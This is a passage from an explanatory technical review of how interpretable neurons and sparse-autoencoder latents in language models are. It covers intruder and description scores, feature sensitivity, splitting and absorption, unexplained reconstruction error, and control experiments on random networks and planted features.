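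Even a small share of unclear neurons can mean many of them in a single computation. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to stay within the permitted loss. If 10% of these had no single main role, about 28,600 such neurons would be involved in processing each token. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Choi and colleagues had noted a similar limit, that their descriptions cover what a neuron responds to but not how the network reaches its decisions.

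## Surveys of features learned by sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders became popular because their latents were far easier to describe than the neurons of the same network. The early surveys mostly checked whether the passages that activate a latent have something in common. Later work also examined whether a latent activates whenever its concept appears, and which of the network's concepts have no latent. Sparse autoencoders do less well on these two tests than on the first.

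### The first surveys

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons and latents in a blinded test, using a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, and one of the co-authors scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which means that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a latent scored 12, and they regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

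The difference between latents and neurons was smaller in a test of how they affect the output. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of what activates a unit and then judged which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on residual stream activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on a full-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and another to many kinds of error in computer code.

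Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations, and its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. Most latents were also not just copies of neurons, since 82% of those in the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

The larger dictionaries contained many dead latents:

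| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. Dead latents don't make the live ones less accurate, and Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce their number. But they mean a dictionary's size can be much larger than the number of candidate features it contains.

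### How many latents people can recognise

A poor description can lower a latent's score, so *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests latents without descriptions. A reader sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages have similar activation strengths, and the test is repeated at ten levels of strength, so it covers both weak and strong activations.

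Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 105 latents from dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time at the highest activation levels. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. If a reader either sees the pattern or guesses at random, 64% accuracy means the reader saw the pattern in 55% of trials (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64).

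The scores of individual latents are less certain because a person typically saw only 10 to 20 trials for each. With 15 trials, the measured score of a latent whose true accuracy is 64% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so some of the latents that scored above 80% probably did so by chance.

Language models can do the same test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. Scores from older tests that rely on descriptions had lower correlations with human accuracy, 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. A survey that uses detection alone may therefore rank latents quite differently from a person looking at the examples.

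In another version of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one activates it more or less strongly than the rest. If a latent stood for a single property that is either present or absent, its weak and strong activations would look alike, and a model could only guess which passage was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both monosemantic and binary. Some may represent a property that comes in degrees, and others may respond weakly to things outside their main concept.

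The success rate can be lower outside language. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the intruder test to 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Accuracy was significantly better than chance for only 61 latents (43%), and fewer may have met the paper's stricter standard of 50% accuracy. The 141 latents came from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency. Almost none of the latents that fire more often had been clearly interpretable.

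Description scores also depend on the tools used, as they do for neurons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had one language model describe latents and another score the descriptions, then swapped their roles. For the most important latents in a dictionary for Pythia-1.4B, the average score was 0.551 with one assignment of roles and 0.669 with the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the dictionary to bypass massive activations, which are a few values far larger than the rest, raised the two averages to 0.732 and 0.743. The same change lowered the scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

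*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated interpretation scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. A high score is also weak evidence of learned structure, because Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with parts frozen at random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### Latents and labelled concepts

Another approach is to start with concepts people have already labelled. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) used five datasets with labels such as parts of speech, emotions and news topics. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. They measured the overlap between a dataset's lists as the number of units on every list divided by the number on at least one. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma-2-2B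 itself and about 18% in a dictionary of 16,000 latents.

A unit can respond to two concepts and still distinguish them, for example by activating at around 20 for sports news and around 60 for business news. To allow for this, Fereidouni and colleagues compare the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each of the k concepts:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of the average of the k distributions minus the average of their entropies. Separability is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For news topics, average separability was 0.366 in the model, 0.650 in the dictionary of 16,000 latents and 0.709 in one of 65,000. For emotions, the dictionaries scored only moderately higher than the model, at 0.431 and 0.446 against 0.322.

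Two design choices favour the dictionaries. The "neurons" are coordinates of the model's hidden state, possibly the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special role. A unit also gets the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a latent that fires on a single sports article in the dataset would get a perfect score. If half the latents did this and the rest scored 0.3, the average would be 0.65, about the same as the smaller dictionary's score for news topics.

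The results show that latents overlap less than the model's coordinates. A comparison with an equally sparse random dictionary would make it clearer how much of the improvement comes from learned concepts and how much from latents seldom firing.

### Why clean examples can mislead

Most of these tests start from passages that activate the latent, so they measure how often the concept is present when the latent fires. They don't measure the latent's sensitivity, which is how often it fires when the concept is present.

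Suppose a concept appears in 10,000 passages out of 10 million, and a latent fires on 1,000 of those passages and nowhere else. Every example a reader sees will contain the concept, so the latent will look perfect, even though it misses 90% of the concept's appearances. Automated scoring probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the scorer checked 50 random passages where the latent doesn't fire, the chance that any of them contained the concept would be only about 4%.

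Bricken and colleagues found a mild case of this in a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Even so, the latent failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a second latent for Arabic script fired instead.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a way to measure sensitivity for thousands of latents. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, because a vague description might have led it to write passages that shouldn't activate the latent.

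One survey sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B and applied two filters. A latent had to provide at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text, and it had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after they were cut to about 20 tokens. Of the 2,061 latents that passed, 1,347 had a description score of at least 0.9, which is 65% of those that passed and 13% of the original sample. Some of the removed latents may also have clear meanings.

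Of the 1,347 latents with high description scores, 82 activated on no more than half of their new passages, and 23 of these on no more than a fifth. To check whether flawed passages explained these failures, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare the new passages with real examples, without saying which were which. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for real examples themselves.

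The 82 latents are only 6% of those with high scores, but the test is lenient. It leaves out rare latents, and the new passages closely resemble ones that already activate the latent. For example, a latent labeled "harmful requests" might fire only on questions about weapons. Given those questions as examples, GPT-4.1-mini would write more questions about weapons, so the latent would score well even though it missed every request for help with fraud. A high sensitivity score therefore doesn't show that a latent covers everything its label suggests.

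A small change in wording can also stop a latent from activating. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared prompts containing a noun with prompts that added an adjective, and found latents that were active on the first but not on the second. These latents tended only weakly to have lower description scores, so the scores would be of little use for detecting the problem.

Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get larger. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. They found the same trend in seven types of sparse autoencoder.

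### Splitting and absorption

One reason may be that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, an effect researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

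Splitting can be useful, since several specific latents may reveal more than a single general one. But it makes the number of latents a poor guide to the number of concepts, because one survey could count eleven successes for San Francisco where another counted one.

Feature absorption is more harmful, because it leaves unexpected gaps in a general latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents that track the first letter of a word. One latent for Gemma-2-2B seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't fire on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", fired instead and also carried the information about the first letter.

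The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that each is present with strength 1 when the word is "short". If a separate latent represents each direction, the activations sum to 2 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. But the second latent can instead point along the sum of the two directions, with the first inactive on this word. The sum has length √2, so the second latent alone reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41, which lowers the L1 penalty to about 1.41λ. A TopK dictionary also benefits, because it uses one of its k active latents instead of two.

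Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. This suggests that absorption can occur wherever one concept implies another, as "algebra" implies "mathematics".

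Ablation experiments confirmed that the model used the absorbed information. Ablating the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction was removed before the ablation.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes its place. They also used labelled examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations. The probe did better than the best latents in any of the Gemma dictionaries, so the activations contained the information even when the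 expected latent failed to activate.

Feature splitting and absorption seem to have little effect on automated interpretation scores. *C²R* (2026) changes the training of sparse autoencoders to reduce both, and the scores did not change significantly.

A larger dictionary can be a worse match for human concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared latents from two image models with human-labelled concepts. It allowed several latents together to match one concept, so splitting a concept across latents did not by itself count as a failure. Dictionaries of moderate size still gave the best results.

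### Concepts with no latent

In small dictionaries, many concepts have no latent of their own. Templeton and colleagues tested this with things that Claude 3 Sonnet knew. For example, when asked, the model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32.

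"Scaling Monosemanticity" searched for latents for each concept by giving the model a prompt that named the concept and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described each latent, and a person judged whether the description identified the concept specifically. This method would have missed a latent that ranked sixth or had a vague description, so the dictionary may contain latents for a few more London boroughs than the search found.

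A reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Combinations of latents may also identify some boroughs, but anyone looking for a single latent to monitor or change would not find one.

Whether a concept has its own latent depends strongly on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and estimated how common each was from word counts in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of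 live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is roughly once in 12 million tokens.

By this rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents, some 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. Claude 3 Sonnet and the dictionaries were trained on similar text, so it is unclear whether the rare concepts were missing because the model represented them poorly or because they appeared too rarely in the autoencoder's training data.

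### The error that no latent accounts for

Another way to estimate coverage is to look at what the reconstruction leaves out. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with reconstructions from the main dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and a dictionary with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. They caution that the last few percent may require many more latents, so preserving 79% of the contribution does not mean that the dictionary captured 79% of the features.

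In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error e = x − x̂ that remains when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation x as x̂. They looked for the matrix B that best predicts this error from the activation, so that e ≈ Bx. If the dictionary lacks a latent for some direction, the error will contain whatever lies along that direction, and a matrix can recover much of it. The nonlinear error is the part that B cannot predict.

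About half of the error was predictable in this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if larger dictionaries learn features that smaller ones missed. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token was the same.

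If this trend continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind will never remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents than the other, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features. It still affects the model, because both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size. Using the output of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced the nonlinear error somewhat, but it remains unclear what this error consists of.

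### Features that need more than one direction

Sparse autoencoders may not suit some features. A latent can only add a larger or smaller amount of one fixed direction, which suits a property that varies in degree. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months as points around another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

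Placing the days of the week on a circle takes two coordinates. If day d is at an angle of 360d/7 degrees, its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle, and adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees. A single direction captures only part of this structure. Along Monday's direction, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value because they are equally far from Monday on either side.

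Several latents together can still cover a curved shape. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes this in dictionaries trained on artificial data containing spheres, rings and other shapes. Sometimes each point had its own latent, and sometimes a few shared latents served as coordinates for the whole shape. In real language models, Goodfire found an intermediate arrangement in which each latent covers one region and overlaps with others. For example, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, each covering part of a single temperature scale.

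A survey that scored these two latents separately would count two successes without recording that the scale was missing. To recover such shapes, Goodfire groups latents by how they fire together and then examines the space each group spans. This method has revealed several curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B, which means that a single latent may be the wrong unit to count.

Researchers disagree about how continuous these shapes are. The 2024 paper found that the circles represent time as continuous, so that positions between the days have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. Moving an activation around the ring in equal steps changed the model's later processing very little near each day but rapidly between days. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a time of day to the prompt shifted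 the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. The activations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text, with little between them.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, the circular representation of the days of the week is a less serious problem for sparse autoencoders than it seems. Seven latents, one for each day, could identify the day correctly, but their descriptions would leave out the order of the days, which the models need for counting forward from Monday.

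## Control experiments with random networks and planted features

The surveys' success rates are hard to judge without testing the same methods on cases where the right answer is known. Researchers run the methods on random networks, which have learned nothing, so any structure the methods report must come from something other than training. They also plant known features in artificial data and count how many a method recovers. Sparse autoencoders do worse on both tests than their scores on real models would suggest, although the results depend a lot on what the researchers randomise and measure.

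### What a null model leaves in place

A null model works like the placebo in a drug trial. It lacks the thing under investigation but otherwise resembles the real case as closely as possible, so the difference between the two results shows how much that thing contributed. Researchers have randomised different parts of the procedure, and each choice tests a different claim:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays in place | What a large difference would show |
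|---|---|---|
| the network's weights | the text, and usually a fixed vector for each token | training created the structure |
| the vector for each occurrence of a token | the trained weights | the structure depends on the text |
| part of the dictionary | the trained network and its activations | training that part of the dictionary matters |
| the axes of a layer | everything the layer represents | the neurons' own axes are special |

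A network with random weights still receives real text, in which some words are more common than others, and it usually maps each token to the same input vector. A method for finding structure can pick up these regularities even in an untrained network.

A large difference in score between the trained network and the random one is good evidence of structure. The lack of a difference is harder to interpret, because the trained network may have no more structure than the random one, or the score may be too crude to measure the extra structure.

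### Rotating the axes of an image network

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an influential early control, tested whether single units in an image network are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Previous work had found that they were not, which would make it pointless to study neurons one at a time. The test used a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places.

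They used a large set of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions labelled as each concept:

overlap = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size would pass if they shared about 8% of their area. A count of detectors would mean little by itself, but the control uses the same threshold for both sides of the comparison.

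The control experiment randomly rotated the axes defined by the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it and produce the same outputs. The new axes matched 80% fewer interpretable concepts than the original ones, whereas they would have matched about as many if such concepts lay along most directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also found a significant drop in two other versions of AlexNet.

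In AlexNet, then, the neurons' own axes were specially aligned with concepts, matching five times as many as random axes did. The matches on random axes give an idea of how many this method would find without any special alignment. But the rotated layer represents exactly the same things as the original, so the test shows only where the structure lies and doesn't measure how much there is.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

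Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at several depths, with 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions and 32 latents active per token. They did this for the trained models and for four altered versions:

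- Two versions had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of them also had random embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector, while the other kept the trained embeddings.
- Another version used the saved weights from before training began.
- A noise control kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

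Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 latents sampled from each dictionary, then did the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that the model would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to 0.5. Detection gave similar results. Explained variance also did not clearly separate the trained and random networks, though it was often far lower for the noise control. Only the smaller models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, showed a noticeable gap in description scores between the trained and random networks.

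A sample of 100 latents is enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, each average would have a standard error of about 0.015. Heap and colleagues repeated the work with five seeds, but only for the smallest model. They found the same pattern in dictionaries of different sizes for Pythia-160M, and in dictionaries trained on ten times as much text for two of the models.

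The description scores did sometimes reflect the quality of a dictionary. Training a dictionary for Pythia-1B on only a million tokens made its scores fall sharply in the deeper layers. But a dictionary with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token scored about as well as the full-sized ones, even though its reconstructions were clearly worse.

The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title is limited to a claim about the metrics, and according to the text, sparse autoencoders may capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

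### Single tokens and broader concepts

The sample latents that Heap and colleagues published suggest why random networks scored so well. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 20 fires on the token "Stark" in the names of an orchestra from Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the Marvel character Tony Stark. A latent in another version fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the Russian surname Dovlatov. Each latent's passages have only the token in common.

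Latents like these are easy to describe accurately, because a scorer given the token can find nearly every activation. A dictionary can also hold many of them. The one for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000 latents, roughly five for each token in the model's vocabulary.

To measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues take its strongest examples and calculate the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t. They then compute the entropy:

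H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that deeper layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the latents of the noise control also had consistently high entropy. The informative cases are latents that fire on many different tokens and still have accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues found such latents in the trained networks, but in the random networks, latents that fired on more tokens usually had worse descriptions.

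A single-token latent isn't necessarily a mistake, because trained networks also represent the token they are currently processing, but it gives little information about what the network learned.

### Two explanations for the structure in random networks

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks yield sparse, describable latents. One is that the input already contains features in superposition and a random network preserves them. For a single matrix of weights this follows from simple algebra. Suppose that an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

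Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of the same sparse features in new directions, so a dictionary could find them there as well.

Alternatively, random networks may create sparse structure or make it stronger. To test this, researchers planted 512 features in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. They passed this data through a small MLP with random weights and, for comparison, did the same with random noise that had the same mean and spread. Before the MLP, the data with planted features needed far fewer active latents than the noise for the same quality of reconstruction. After the MLP, the difference was small, because the MLP's outputs were fairly sparse even when its input was noise.

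They ran similar tests on word vectors from GloVe, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers. These vectors also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Both explanations therefore have some support, but the experiments don't show which matters more in a full transformer.

Their noise control suggests that the second explanation alone is not enough. When each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, the descriptions did little better than guessing. Sparse activity in a layer can be described only if it corresponds to something in the text, and the most obvious candidate in a random network is the token's identity.

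### Smaller models with clearer differences

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023 and drew a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, which kept the distribution of the weights but destroyed their arrangement, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them convincingly. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

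They also pointed out that a dictionary learns only from activations, with no information about how the rest of the network uses them. So if a latent that fires on Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the match between its input and its effect must come from the network.

According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores separated the trained and random versions of this one-layer model, which fits their own results for small Pythia models. Dictionary size does not seem to explain why the difference shrinks in larger models. A dictionary of 4,096 latents cannot give every common token its own latent, but their smallest dictionary for Pythia-1B was that size and scored about as well as the large ones.

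### Chess and Othello

Board games allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows exactly what the network should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. The training data listed only the moves, so the models had to infer the positions of the pieces. The researchers defined 768 properties for chess, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares, and 128 for Othello.

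Their coverage score checks whether individual latents correspond to these properties. It uses F1, a measure that combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For each property, they found the latent with the highest F1, then averaged these F1 scores over all properties. For the board reconstruction score, they selected every latent that was at least 95% precise for a property in 1,000 games. They then used all the selected latents together to predict the board in another 1,000 games, treating a property as present when a latent selected for it was active.

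| Source of the prediction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores leave little doubt that training created this structure. The coverage scores for Othello are weaker evidence. Each colour occupies a little over a quarter of the squares on average over a typical game, so a latent that was always active would have an F1 of around 0.4. The chess score of 0.48 is stronger evidence, because a given piece is on a given square much less often.

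Heap and colleagues suggest that board games give a different result because language is sparse in a way that matches its meaning. The word "serendipitous" is rare, for instance, and so is the idea it expresses, but useful chess concepts need not be rare. Another likely reason is that the board position never appears in the input. A random network can carry forward the token for a knight's move to f3, but it would have to keep track of the game to represent whether the knight is still there ten moves later.

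In the same experiment, a linear probe trained with the correct answers could recover almost the whole board from the trained network's activations, showing that they contained this information. But a typical property had no latent in the dictionaries that matched it closely. The high reconstruction scores mean that much of the information was spread across several precise latents, each covering only some of the cases.

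Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved both board scores (coverage and board reconstruction) but did not change reconstruction quality at a given sparsity, which the usual scores measure.

### Concepts in the signs of activations

A very different method found almost nothing in untrained language models. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, study whether each number in the residual stream is positive or negative and ignore its size. They test 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and grammatical terms, each with about 50 example tokens. If a number is positive for a share p of a concept's tokens and a share q of all other tokens, its score for that concept is

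score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

A score of 0.5 means the sign carries no information about the concept, and 1 means it separates the concept's tokens perfectly. A concept counts as detectable if at least one position in the stream scores 0.75 or more.

All 175 concepts were detectable in the trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and none were detectable when the weights were random. In Mistral 7B, 168 of 171 concepts were detectable with trained weights and 11 of 175 with random weights. The average score in the random networks was between 0.60 and 0.68, close to the scores of random token lists in the trained models.

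Nalagatla and colleagues also searched for concepts without using labels. In 200 attempts on each random network, they found only one group, a meaningless one in the random version of Mistral that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The same search in trained models found tens or hundreds of thousands of groups.

This method avoids the main problem with random networks, because a latent for one token would not count as a concept. A concept requires around 50 different words to share a pattern of signs, and nothing makes words with related meanings do so when their starting vectors are random.

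Nalagatla and colleagues found nearly all the same concepts in the trained embedding tables, before any layer had processed the tokens. Their random networks also had random embeddings, so the comparison shows that training matters but not how much the layers contribute. Combining trained embeddings with random layers, as Heap and colleagues did in one version, would separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the layers.

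They also plotted every number in the residual stream across the layers and saw a lattice of expanding diamonds that looked the same for every prompt. The lattice also appeared in random networks for language, images and sound. Training changed its shape, but someone who had looked only at trained networks could easily have concluded that the networks had learned the whole pattern.

### Looking for features that researchers planted

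Tests on random networks reveal false discoveries but not missed features. To count misses, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features present in each example. They then trained dictionaries with settings matching the data, using 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

They tested TopK and three other popular designs. BatchTopK sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of examples rather than for each example, JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. A planted feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent was above 0.8.

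When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200) but still explained about 67% of the variance.

In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

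Good reconstruction is weak evidence here because a dictionary of random directions could reconstruct the data well without containing a single planted feature. In a rough calculation, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Removing the part of the vector along that direction reduces its squared length by about 12%. If each of 20 such steps removed the same share, less than a tenth of the squared length would be left.

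The recovery rates also depend on whether one counts distinct features or their occurrences in the data. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the top 8% would account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. By that count, TopK would have missed very little, and even the other designs would have found more than half. For someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept, however, the lower percentages are the relevant ones.

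Easier tests have given much better results. In a simulation with only four features, Chanin and colleagues recovered them perfectly when they were independent. Heap and colleagues recovered the features in their toy data almost perfectly, with two features per dimension and a well-chosen penalty. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension to match the size of the dictionaries that researchers use in practice. Nobody knows how many features a real network has per dimension, so it is unclear which test is closer to reality.

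The planted features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real features. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a planted feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs, although every design explained at least 77% of the variance.

### Dictionaries with random parts

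Real networks have no list of planted features to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three versions that could not fully learn. The first fixed the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, at random values. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move during training, but it had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third fixed the encoder's weights instead.

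They trained these dictionaries on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and reported that the restricted versions nearly matched the ordinary ones. For Gemma, the accuracy of using a latent's description to predict whether it would fire was 0.87 with the restricted dictionary and 0.90 with the ordinary one.

They also tested whether one latent could identify a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Accuracy was 0.69 with a restricted dictionary and 0.72 with an ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

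Another test tried to edit the model's knowledge by replacing some of the latents for one city with those for another. A good edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken in Paris as French. A restricted dictionary scored 0.73 and an ordinary one scored 0.72.

These comparisons use whichever restricted version did best on each test. The full results for one design, BatchTopK, in layer 12 of Gemma show larger differences:

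| Dictionary | Explained variance | Identifying concepts | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored only slightly higher. In the other Gemma layer and in Llama, even the fully trained dictionaries scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so those results are weak evidence about whether training a dictionary helps.

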